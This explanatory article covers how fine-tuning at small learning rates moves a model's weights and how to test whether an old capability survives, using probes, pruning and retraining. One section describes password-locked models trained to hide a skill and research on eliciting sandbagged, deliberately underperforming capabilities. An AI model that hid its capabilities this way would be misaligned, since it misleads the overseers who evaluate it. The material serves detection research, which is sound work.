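# Fine-tuning with small learning rates: when it leaves a model's capabilities intact

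## What fine-tuning at a small learning rate does to a model's weights

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A small model has a few hundred million weights, and a large one has hundreds of billions. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly, so developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. The learning rate is the number that scales each change to the weights, and developers usually set it much lower for fine-tuning than for pretraining.

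Anyone who wants to add a skill to a model without losing others, or to remove a skill, has reason to check the natural assumption that small weight changes do little harm. A first step is to work out how far the weights can move.

### The update rule

The commonest kind of fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Each training example pairs a prompt $x_i$ with a response $y_i$. As *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) writes it, training minimises the loss

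$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model assigns to the example response. The loss is low when the model would probably have written the example answers anyway.

Training lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step the software takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient $g$, which gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. It then moves the weights the other way:

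$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, g.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Under this plain rule, how far a weight moves depends on the gradient as well as the learning rate, so a steep enough gradient produces a large step even when the rate is small.

Hardly anyone trains language models with the plain rule. Developers use variants of an optimizer called Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, built from two running averages per weight: $\hat m$, the recent average of the gradient, and $\hat v$, the recent average of its square. The update becomes

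$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon},$$

with $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiply every gradient by a thousand and both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ grow a thousandfold, so the step stays the same. What survives is a measure of how consistently the gradient has pointed one way. If it has been constant, the ratio is 1 and the weight moves by exactly $\eta$. If it flips sign from batch to batch, $\hat m$ averages out towards zero and the weight barely moves. Kingma and Ba concluded that the learning rate approximately bounds the size of each step. Under Adam, then, the rate works much like a speed limit.

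### How far a weight can travel

If each of 10,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.000001 pushes a weight the same way, the weight moves by about 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01. At a rate of 0.0001, the same number of steps can move it by about 1.

Those numbers mean little without the size of a typical weight. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured it in five open models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found medians between about 0.010 and 0.018. In principle, then, the faster run could move a typical weight by 50 to 100 times its own size. Even the slower run could move it far enough to cancel or double it, so a low learning rate does not by itself guarantee a small change.

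In practice, the steps usually don't all go in the same direction. As a crude model, suppose each step is full size and its direction is random. After 10,000 steps, the weight will typically be only about 100 steps (the square root of 10,000) from its starting value. At the lower rate, that is a change of 0.0001, or around 1% of a typical weight. Real training falls somewhere between this random movement and steps that all go the same way. Kingma and Ba expected the steps to shrink as training approaches an optimum, because the average gradient shrinks there while its noise remains.

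The ceiling is also only approximate, since a single Adam step can exceed the learning rate. This happens when large gradients follow a long run of very small ones, because $\hat m$ reacts within a few steps while $\hat v$ lags behind. Miahi and Belilovsky proved that no step exceeds ten times the learning rate with Adam's default settings, or about 1.41 times with the settings used for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They then constructed a sequence designed to produce large steps, with 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by large constant ones, and got a peak of 6.57 times the learning rate under the defaults. In ordinary training they expect the ratio to stay near 1, though they had not measured it directly. Weight decay, a common addition that pulls every weight slightly towards zero, adds another term to the step, which is also scaled by the learning rate.

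Very low rates run into a different limit, the precision of the arithmetic. Models commonly compute in BF16, a 16-bit number format that rounds away changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's value. Miahi and Belilovsky trained their five models at a rate of 0.000003 using reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good outputs instead of supplying answers to imitate. After each step, about 99% of the weights had the same rounded value as before. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small steps can add up until they change the rounded values the model computes with. At this rate, a weight of 0.01 needs around 13 full steps in one direction before its rounded value changes.

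How far a model's weights move during fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much the model's earlier abilities suffer. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) tracked this distance using three standard measures, each in absolute and relative form, and saw no noticeable difference between runs that ruined earlier abilities and runs that preserved them. The direction of the movement presumably matters too. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) compared weight matrices before and after fine-tuning and found that their singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs, hardly changed. The directions that the matrices stretch rotated by 25 to 30 degrees for the strongest and by up to about 90 degrees for the weakest. The large angles may be less significant than they sound, because a small change to the weights can rotate directions a long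 way when many of them have nearly equal strength.

### Steps, batch size and schedule

The ceiling is the sum of the rates over all the steps, so it depends as much on the number of steps as on the rate. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) gives a fine-tuning recipe with a peak rate of 0.00002, 957 steps and a linear schedule. A linear schedule ordinarily lowers the rate in a straight line to zero, so the average rate is half the peak and the ceiling is about 957 × 0.00001, or just under 0.01. The slow run above has about the same ceiling, although its peak rate is twenty times lower.

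Batch size affects the ceiling by changing the number of steps, which equals the number of examples times the number of epochs (passes through the data), divided by the batch size. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey and practical guide, includes a set-up that fine-tunes a 14-billion-parameter coding model on about 75,000 examples for three epochs, with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.000001. This takes roughly 880 steps, which puts the ceiling below 0.001. With a batch size of 16, the same data would take about 14,000 steps and the ceiling would rise to 0.014 at the same learning rate.

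A larger batch also gives a less noisy gradient because it averages over more examples. Joshi and colleagues write that large batches help keep training stable at high learning rates, while at low rates smaller batches suffice and may work better because they allow more steps. In their sweeps on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the model generally learned the new task as well or better with smaller batches, as long as the rate stayed below the level where severe forgetting began. The extra steps did not appear to cause more forgetting.

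The result of fine-tuning depends on more than the product of the learning rate and the number of steps. When Joshi and colleagues trained for three epochs instead of two at the same low rate, the model learned the new task marginally better, but it still did worse on that task than models trained for two epochs at higher rates. At least over that range, the extra epoch did not fully make up for the lower rate.

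### Low-rank adapters

Many developers do not update the full set of weights at all. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, beside it. In the form that *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) uses, the model computes with

$$W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where the rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices (8, 16 or 32 in that work) and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. It also confines the change to at most 16 independent directions.

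The ceiling from the worked example does not carry over directly, because the learning rate limits how far the entries of $A$ and $B$ move, while the change to an original weight is a scaled sum of products of those entries. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) adds up the largest possible steps in the same way for a set-up with only eight trainable numbers. It proves that after ten Adam steps from a fresh start, the vector of these numbers has moved at most 28.75 times the learning rate. This is almost exactly the distance it would move if each number changed by one learning rate per step, always in the same direction. But this bound applies only to the adapter's own numbers, and how much the model changes also depends on what they multiply.

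LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, according to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, documentation from an AI company that offers a fine-tuning service. The primer warns that people often keep their full fine-tuning rate by mistake when they switch to LoRA. A LoRA rate of 0.0001 may therefore be as conservative as a full fine-tuning rate of 0.00001. The comparison can also depend on the adapter's rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) finds that the best rate either stays roughly constant across ranks or falls in inverse proportion to rank, depending on how the adapter is initialised and scaled.

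### What counts as a small rate

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) defines a small learning rate relative to the model's average pretraining rate, which is the definition that best fits common practice. It restricts its study to fine-tuning at a rate often one to three orders of magnitude below that average, and its main experiments test one tenth and one hundredth of it.

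Current recipes cover much of that range. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) uses a peak rate of 0.0000005, which falls to a tenth of that over a single epoch with a batch size of 16. The model's developers combined this low rate with a penalty for departing from the base model's predictions, to keep the tuned model close to its base. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses 0.00002, forty times as much, to fine-tune all the weights of three models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. *UltraX* (2026) uses 0.00003 for a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

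No single learning rate is safe in every setup. *UltraX* reports that 0.00003 worked, but in the fine-tuning experiments of *Features as Rewards* (2026), the same rate often produced an unstable model that wrote gibberish. Lowering the rate to 0.000006 with the same batch size fixed the problem. Not everyone lowers the rate for fine-tuning. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models of up to 375 billion parameters, mostly kept the recipe from the last stage before post-training, changing the number of steps and the way the rate decays. Its supervised fine-tuning stage used 250 billion tokens or more per model, and at that scale fine-tuning is hard to distinguish from continued pretraining.

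### Retention and persistence

Fine-tuning can preserve a capability in two senses. The first is retention, which is how well the model still scores on its earlier tasks. Joshi and colleagues measure it as average accuracy on a set of earlier tasks after fine-tuning, minus the same average before. The second is persistence, which concerns the inside of the model. Jain and colleagues say a model possesses a capability if a simple linear readout from one of its layers gives the right answer, whether or not the model outputs it.

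A model can lose accuracy on a task while keeping the underlying capability, as a counting experiment by Jain and colleagues shows. They pretrained a small model on artificial strings, where it learned to count how often the letter *a* occurs, then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting the *a*s as before and adding one. If it did this for every question, it would answer three when asked to count the *a*s in a string with two, even though it had computed the correct count one step before the output. The measurements are consistent with this. In those runs, when pretraining had included little practice at counting *b*, accuracy on the old task fell sharply, but a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations) could still recover the number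 of *a*s, most clearly after fine-tuning at the lower learning rate. Jain and colleagues call the thin learned change a wrapper.

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. Researchers usually diagnose it from scores on earlier tasks. In their learning-rate comparisons, Joshi and colleagues call forgetting catastrophic when average accuracy on those tasks drops by more than 12 percentage points, and mild when it drops by more than 2. A low score can mean that the model has lost the capability, or that the capability remains but no longer affects the output.

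Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning does to a model's capabilities, and why. Jain and colleagues argue that fine-tuning at the small learning rates in common use rarely alters the underlying capabilities and mostly makes a small change on top of them. Others, according to Joshi and colleagues, argue that supervised fine-tuning tends to destroy earlier capabilities because it trains the model on answers it didn't generate. Joshi and colleagues dispute this, attributing much of the reported forgetting to the chosen settings, above all too high a learning rate. They argue that lower rates can often teach the new task nearly as well with little loss of earlier capabilities.

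## How to test whether a capability has survived fine-tuning

To tell whether a capability is lost or only cut off from the output, we need a testable definition and more than one test, because every available test can give the wrong answer.

### A definition that looks past the output

Jain and colleagues split each input $x$ into two parts: $x_i$ identifies the task ("count the *a*s") and $x_d$ is the data to work on (the string). A capability $\mathcal{C}$ is a function $f_{\mathcal{C}}$ that maps the data to the right answer, and $X_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the set of inputs that call for it. A model $M$ with $L$ layers possesses the capability if

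$$\forall x \in X_{\mathcal{C}},\ \exists\, l \le L:\quad \mathrm{Read}_l(M(x)) = f_{\mathcal{C}}(x_d).$$

For every input in the set, a linear readout of some layer $l$ gives the right answer. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, which are the numbers the layer computes for that input.

The set of inputs has to be stated because capabilities have limits. Jain and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder, which can only add numbers of up to eight bits. Similarly, a model that can judge the sentiment of a text in one language may fail in another. Jain and colleagues call the definition idealised because few real capabilities work on every input, so in experiments high accuracy has to be enough. Read literally, the formula also allows a different layer for each input, but the experiments are stricter and test one layer at a time on all the inputs.

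The definition doesn't consider whether the model uses the answer. Under it, a counting model still has the old capability if a probe can recover the count, even if the model's output no longer gives users that count.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines capability by behaviour. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across representative inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A prompt that asks for a professional translator's work is reasonable, while one that includes a French–English dictionary supplies the skill itself. If a suitable prompt exists but the tester doesn't know it, the capability is hidden from that tester. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a capability's absence is hard to prove, because there may always be a prompt that nobody has tried.

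Below, a positive result is one that suggests the capability survived, and a false positive is a positive result from a model that has lost it.

### Scores before and after

The cheapest test is to score the model on old and new tasks before and after fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues turn the scores into two differences:

$$\Delta_{\mathsf{L}} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\text{after}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\text{before}), \qquad \Delta_{\mathsf{R}} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{prior}}(\text{after}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{prior}}(\text{before}).$$

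Joshi and colleagues measure the gain on the new task with the learning difference $\Delta_{\mathsf{L}}$ and retention with the retention difference $\Delta_{\mathsf{R}}$. Neither means much alone. A model that has barely changed will have a retention difference near zero, so they chose new tasks on which the base model had plenty of room to improve.

In one run, Qwen2.5-7B learned to pick the right software tools for a request. Its accuracy on that task rose from 41.2% to 67.4% (a learning difference of +26.1 percentage points), while its average on six earlier benchmarks fell from 65.0% to 54.3% (a retention difference of −10.7 points).

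The results behind the average were uneven. Accuracy at following explicit instructions dropped from 73.3% to 40.1%, and a coding score fell from 64.0% to 47.4%. The model lost barely a point on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and gained two points on another test with fixed answer options. Joshi and colleagues saw the same pattern in their wider experiments, where most of the loss was on tasks that require free-form answers. A model that still knows the material but has learned a new way of writing would produce this pattern. The researchers suggest testing the same capabilities in multiple-choice form to distinguish lost knowledge from difficulty expressing it.

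A lower score after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model has lost a capability. Sometimes the scoring method causes the drop. Joshi and colleagues replaced the default scoring of one coding benchmark because harmless formatting differences could change the result, and they graded the programs by running them instead.

A score that holds up is better evidence than one that falls, since a model can hardly keep giving right answers without working them out. False positives arise when the fine-tuning data overlaps with the old test and reteaches it, or when gains on some old tasks hide losses on others in the average. The safeguards are to remove overlapping questions, report each task separately and repeat the run with several random seeds. Overlap is hard to remove. Joshi and colleagues deleted 44 exact duplicates of training items from a test set of bar-exam questions, but many of the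 remaining questions were still rewordings of training items.

### Linear probes at every layer

A linear probe applies the formal definition in practice. Jain and colleagues freeze the fine-tuned model, run it on fresh examples of the old task and record the activations after each block of layers, at the position where the answer should appear. They then train a linear classifier for each block to predict the right answer from its activations. In their counting experiments, they trained each probe for 4,000 steps on a six-block model with about 3 million parameters. Probing the pretrained model in the same way shows how readable the answer was after each block before fine-tuning.

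If the fine-tuned model's curve matches the original's, the information is still there. The obvious objection is that the probe has had training of its own and may have learned the task rather than found the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that has become standard. They train a second probe of the same kind on random labels, which it can only learn by itself, and compute

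$$\text{selectivity} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}.$$

High selectivity suggests that the probe is reading information in the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, a tester can't tell whether the probe has found relevant structure or exploited something spurious.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives an example of a clean result. It used control probes with the same capacity and training budget as the real ones, but trained them on true labels shuffled across sequences. On a task that involves tracking whether a count is odd or even, the real probes reached at least 99.97% accuracy, while the control probes stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

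*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task with random labels fell substantially when the probe used representations from a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representations as well as the probe, so selectivity is not a pure measure of how much the probe has learned on its own.

A subtler false positive matters more for fine-tuning. Suppose the old skill is recognising plot twists. A model that never learned the skill still represents words such as "suddenly" and "unexpected", and a probe could combine them into a decent twist detector. The probe would do badly on random labels, so its selectivity would be high. To catch this, a tester has to measure the same probe's accuracy on a model that never had the capability.

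A failed probe is only weak evidence that the capability is gone. The activations may encode the answer in a form that no linear probe can extract, so it is sensible to try a small nonlinear probe next, with its own random-label control. The knowledge may also be in the weights but not appear in the activations on the test prompts. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, cite models on which probes get low accuracy even though cleverly worded prompts still draw out the knowledge.

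### Pruning what gets in the way

If fine-tuning has put a thin wrapper over an old capability, deleting the wrapper should bring the old behaviour back. Unlike a probe, this test uses the model's own output, so it can show that the rest of the network can use the information.

The difficulty is finding the wrapper. Jain and colleagues run the fine-tuned model on the old task, compute the loss $\mathcal{L}$ against the right answers, and take the gradient $g_i = \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial w_i$ for every weight $w_i$. Setting a weight to zero changes it by $-w_i$, so to a first approximation the loss changes by

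$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx -\,w_i\, g_i.$$

If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is 0.2, their product is 0.1, so deleting the weight should lower the old task's loss by about 0.1. The method ranks the weights by this product and sets the top $K$ to zero in a single step. In some experiments, it deletes whole neurons, each a row of a weight matrix.

If deleting very few units raises accuracy on the old task and lowers it on the new one, this suggests that the capability survived fine-tuning. If accuracy on the new task doesn't change, the deleted units were probably not what fine-tuning added.

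This procedure uses the old task's labels to decide which neurons to delete, which makes it a mild form of training. There are more than $10^{23}$ ways to delete 10 neurons out of 1,000, and a few well-chosen deletions might improve accuracy on a task the model never properly learned. A tester can guard against this by choosing the neurons on one set of examples and measuring accuracy on another, by deleting the same number of neurons at random for comparison, and by applying the whole procedure to a model that never had the capability.

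Accuracy can also rise simply because the damaged model now gives the most common answer every time. Jain and colleagues checked for this by plotting the distribution of answers after pruning, and their model still gave a range of answers.

A model may still have the capability even if pruning fails to restore it. Fine-tuning may have spread the change over too many weights to prune away, or the approximation may become inaccurate when many weights are removed at once, because it treats each deletion as small and independent of the others.

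### Reverse fine-tuning

Reverse fine-tuning trains the fine-tuned model on its original task again and measures how quickly the old skill returns. Jain and colleagues keep the settings of the first fine-tuning but lower the learning rate further. Smaller steps are less able to build a skill from nothing, so a skill that returns quickly at the lower rate is stronger evidence that the model never lost it.

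Retraining a model on a task to test whether it kept the skill also teaches the skill, so any competent model will improve. Deeb and Roger object that relearning time has no reliable baseline. If a skill comes back after 200 steps, you can't tell from that number alone whether the training uncovered the skill or taught it again.

They avoid the problem by testing on different facts from those they retrain on. Their method starts with facts that are independent of one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and applies the removal procedure to all of them. They retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and ask about the rest. Knowing when one treaty was signed doesn't help anyone guess the date of an unrelated flood, so right answers about the held-out facts must come from what the model still held. The method depends on one condition, which a tester can check: the same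 retraining must not improve the held-out answers of a model that never saw any of the facts. Deeb and Roger then compute

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the altered model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

A recovery rate near 1 means that the model has regained nearly all of its original accuracy. Because the questions are multiple-choice, a model that only guesses would still score above zero. With four options and an original accuracy of 80%, guessing would give a recovery rate of about 0.31.

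Deeb and Roger try several learning rates and keep the one that recovers the most, whereas Jain and colleagues deliberately keep the rate low. The facts Deeb and Roger train on don't contain the test answers, so even strong retraining can't reveal them. Jain and colleagues train and test the same skill, so more training makes their result harder to interpret.

Retraining a model on some examples and testing it on others can work for independent facts, but not for a skill like counting, because learning to count in some strings should carry over to others. For skills, a tester can instead vary the source of the retraining data. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) limits retraining to as much data as the model was meant to forget, drawn from the forgotten material, related material or unrelated text. Recovery after training on unrelated text is the strongest evidence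 that the capability survived, because that text couldn't have taught the answers.

Slow relearning can also mislead, because some methods make a model harder to fine-tune in general, as Deeb and Roger note. Such a model would relearn slowly even if the old skill were intact. Training it on an unrelated new task will show whether it learns everything slowly.

### The model that never had the capability

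A result from probing, pruning or retraining is evidence that a capability survived fine-tuning only if a model without the capability would be unlikely to give the same result. The direct way to check is to run the same test on such a model, ideally one with the same architecture and the same pretraining data, except for the data that teaches the capability.

Jain and colleagues built a control model for an experiment on short children's stories. They pretrained models of 91 million parameters to write stories on request, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them in several ways to stop producing twists. They pretrained the control model only on stories without twists. They then trained all the models on stories with twists and counted how often the models wrote them.

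After 3,000 steps, the control model put a twist in 81% of its stories and the six fine-tuned models in 75% to 94%. The control model had only just learned to do this, so the results at that point don't show which models already had the capability. The fine-tuned models improved faster, reaching 44% to 88% after 30 steps, compared with 31% for the control model.

Even that comparison favors the fine-tuned models, because four of the six had never fully stopped writing twists, so they started ahead. The other two started at 12%, the same as the control, and reached 56% and 44% after 30 steps. Nearly all the percentages are rounded sixteenths, which would fit samples of only 16 stories. If so, the gap between 44% and 31% is two stories. Jain and colleagues describe these scores as noisy. Their loss measurements are firmer evidence. The fine-tuned models' loss on stories with twists fell quickly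 to a level that the control never reached.

Pretraining a second model without the capability is affordable at 91 million parameters but not for a large commercial model, and the substitutes are all weaker. A randomly initialised network also lacks basic grammar, so it would learn the capability slowly, and almost any capability would seem to have survived by comparison. A model that learned a related skill is a closer match. For their counting test, Jain and colleagues used a model pretrained to count a different letter. Invented facts work well for testing factual knowledge. Deeb and Roger include random birthdays of made-up people, which no model could know from pretraining.

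### Models trained to hide a skill

A control model guards against detecting a capability that isn't there. To check that their method would also detect a hidden capability, testers need a model that is known to have one.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Giving the password shows how good the hidden capability is. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the capability returned.

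In experiments mainly on models of about 7 billion parameters, a few good demonstrations were often enough to recover hidden performance. On tasks that call for long answers, such as writing code, a single example often recovered most of it. MMLU questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information.

Training a password-locked model on poor demonstrations recovered only part of its skill, no matter how many the researchers used. When the task was explaining mistakes in code, even good reference answers left the model well short of its performance with the password, but training on answers from the strong model it had learned to imitate closed the gap. A failure to recover a capability may therefore be due more to the demonstrations than to the model being tested.

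As with reverse fine-tuning, this test can give false positives because the demonstrations can teach the model the skill. Using very few demonstrations limits this risk, and giving the same ones to a model without the skill measures it. Comparing the result with the demonstrator's accuracy also helps. When a weaker 7-billion-parameter model supplied the examples, the locked models ended up more accurate than that model, which copying alone would not explain.

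Later work covers larger models and still treats this kind of fine-tuning as the standard to match. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) compares a new method with fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. ("Sandbagging" means deliberately performing below one's ability.) *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning the most widely adopted approach. A method that works on password-locked models may not work on capabilities hidden in other ways, though Greenblatt and colleagues got broadly similar results from models that had learned the lock during pretraining.

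### Three invented relearning curves

In a hypothetical test, three models that scored 90% on a task fall to 10% after each is fine-tuned in a different way. A control model that never learned the task also scores 10%. A tester retrains all four on the same data at the same low learning rate.

| Retraining steps | Control | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
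| 10 | 11% | 58% | 11% | 16% |
| 100 | 20% | 86% | 21% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 90% | 89% | 90% |

Suppose that repeating the control run with five random seeds gives between 14% and 27% at step 100.

The capability persisted in model A. After ten training steps, the model had regained more than half of the performance it had lost, while the control had learned almost nothing.

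Model B relearns the capability at the same pace as the control, as it would if fine-tuning had removed the capability. Before concluding that it was removed, the tester should check that model B learns an unrelated task at a normal speed. If model B learns slowly in general, the old capability might still be there.

The result for model C is ambiguous. It scores 41% at step 100, well outside the control's range, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but it needs far more training than model A. Part of the capability may have survived, or fine-tuning may have taught model C something related that makes the task easier to learn. More of the same retraining won't distinguish these explanations, because every model ends up near 90%. Probing for the separate steps of the task or retraining on unrelated text might.

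### An order for the tests

Testers should prepare their comparisons before running any tests. They need examples of the old task that are kept out of all probing, pruning and retraining, the closest available model that never had the capability, and a saved copy of the original model. Pruning and retraining change the weights, so each should start from a fresh copy.

The first step is to compare the model's scores on each old task before and after fine-tuning. If they hold up and the model has clearly learned the new task, further testing is usually unnecessary. If they fall, the next step is to change the prompt, the answer format and the scorer, which takes little effort and often explains part of the drop.

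Probes are the natural next step because they leave the model unchanged. They should cover every layer of the original, fine-tuned and control models, with random-label controls throughout. If the probes find the answer, pruning can then test whether the model can still use it. Pruning needs only one gradient calculation and some rescoring.

Retraining comes last because it takes the most compute and its results are the easiest to misread. The tester should start by training both the fine-tuned model and the control model on a handful of good demonstrations at a low learning rate, recording accuracy at many early steps. When testing for facts, the tester should score only questions that were left out of the retraining. If the capability doesn't return, the tester should try the same recipe on a password-locked model with a comparable skill. If the recipe can't unlock that model either, its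 failure on the fine-tuned model is no evidence that the capability was removed. If it can, the tester can claim only that the capability did not return with that data and that amount of training.

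## The view that fine-tuning changes how capabilities are used, not whether they exist

A model that has just learned to count the letter *b* may fail at counting *a*, which it did perfectly a few thousand training steps earlier. Fine-tuning might have deleted the old skill, strengthened a competing one, or added a small step, called a wrapper, that changes what the model does with the old skill's result. Jain and colleagues argue that fine-tuning at small learning rates usually adds a wrapper. Their evidence comes from models simple enough that they knew exactly which skill to look for.

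### When an old skill helps with a new task

On their account, what happens to an old capability depends on how useful it is for the new task. Write $f_{\mathcal{C}}$ for the old capability, as before, and $g$ for a step that fine-tuning adds after it. The fine-tuned model then computes

$$y = g\big(f_{\mathcal{C}}(x_d)\big).$$

Suppose some $g$ gives the right answer on every fine-tuning example. The old capability is *strongly relevant* if the same $g$ also works on every other example of the new task, and *weakly relevant* if it works only on the fine-tuning examples. In an example from Jain and colleagues, a model that has to continue a film review in the same spirit needs to recognise sentiment, so that capability is strongly relevant. Spotting negative words is only weakly relevant, because it often works but fails on a phrase like "not bad".

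In the counting experiment, the model could find the number of *b*s in some strings by counting the *a*s and adding one, which is $g(n) = n + 1$ where $n$ is the number of *a*s. This shortcut works for *a c b a b b c*, which has two *a*s and three *b*s, but it gives two for *b c a b c c b*, which has three *b*s. Counting *a* is therefore only weakly relevant to counting *b*. Jain and colleagues varied the share of fine-tuning strings that allowed this shortcut from none to all.

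### A counter compiled from a program

Normally nobody knows in advance how a trained network counts, so Jain and colleagues used Tracr, a software library that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Their program counts the *a*s in a string. The compiled model has three blocks. Its attention pattern shows how much each position in the string draws on every other, and is easy to read because attention goes to the *a*s.

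They fine-tuned this model for 10,000 steps to count *b*. Training was prone to instability because most of the compiled weights are zero, so they first added a little random noise and then used gradient descent with momentum instead of an Adam variant. Their learning rates, from 0.0001 to 0.1, are not comparable with rates for Adam, because the size of each step in gradient descent with momentum also depends on the size of the gradient.

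At a learning rate of 0.001, attention stayed on the *a*s whether or not the training data allowed the shortcut. When every training string had the shortcut, the model counted *b*s correctly on 94.3% of test strings with the shortcut and 2.2% of those without it, so it was evidently still counting *a*s and adjusting the result. When the data didn't allow the shortcut, its accuracy was only 27.2%, which suggests that attention hadn't moved because the model had barely learned the new task.

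After fine-tuning without the shortcut at a rate ten times higher, 0.01, the model learned to count *b*s with 98.8% accuracy, and its attention spread to the *b*s while also remaining on the *a*s. When every string contained the shortcut, fine-tuning at the same rate left almost no attention on the *b*s.

The added step was tiny in the models that had learned the shortcut. Setting a single well-chosen weight to zero raised their accuracy at counting *a* by over 60%, but had no such effect on models trained without the shortcut.

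### A model that learned to count

A skill that someone wrote into the weights may be unusually easy to find, so Jain and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters on strings from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that builds a string by repeatedly replacing one symbol with others chosen at random. Each string came with a question encoded as special tokens, such as how many *a*s were in its last 40 positions. The five types of question covered counts, positions and which letter stood where.

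Jain and colleagues controlled how well the model could count *b* before fine-tuning by changing the share of counting questions in pretraining that were about *b*. After 200,000 pretraining steps, a model trained with a 0.1% share answered 27.1% of the questions about *b* correctly, while one trained with a 30% share answered 99.9% correctly. They treat the first model as having only a weakly relevant capability, counting *a*, and the second as having a strongly relevant one, since it can already count *b*.

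The paper's main text and appendix give different fine-tuning rates. The main text sets the medium rate at a tenth of the average pretraining rate and the small rate at a hundredth. The appendix lists a pretraining rate of 0.001 and fine-tuning rates of 0.0001 (large), 0.00001 (medium) and 0.000001 (small), which makes the medium rate a hundredth of the pretraining rate and the small rate a thousandth. The 0.001 may be the peak of a schedule that warms up and then decays, which would explain part of the difference, but such a schedule averages about half its peak, too little to close the gap. The numbers below follow the appendix because its tables list results by those rates.

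After 10,000 fine-tuning steps, the models scored as follows on ordinary strings, which don't have the shortcut. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on the old task of counting *a*, followed by the accuracy on counting *b*.

| Share of *b* in pretraining | Fine-tuning strings | Rate 0.0001 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No shortcut | 9.5 / 100 | 10.2 / 99.8 | 29.0 / 51.8 |
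| 0.1% | All with shortcut | 15.2 / 1.6 | 17.5 / 0 | 2.3 / 0 |
| 30% | No shortcut | 14.7 / 100 | 97.5 / 100 | 99.9 / 99.8 |
| 30% | All with shortcut | 19.0 / 16.0 | 41.2 / 19.6 | 97.6 / 73.9 |

A small learning rate doesn't guarantee good scores on the old task. When *b* had been rare in pretraining, accuracy at counting *a* fell from 100% to 29%, even at the lowest rate and without the shortcut.

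Many of the wrong answers probably came from the model ignoring which letter the question was about. Every fine-tuning question was about *b*, so the model could answer correctly without using the letter named. A model that always gave the number of *b*s would be right about *a* whenever the two counts matched and always wrong on strings with one more *b* than *a*. This fits well with the scores after fine-tuning at the highest rate without the shortcut, which were 9.5% on ordinary strings and 0% on strings with one extra *b*.

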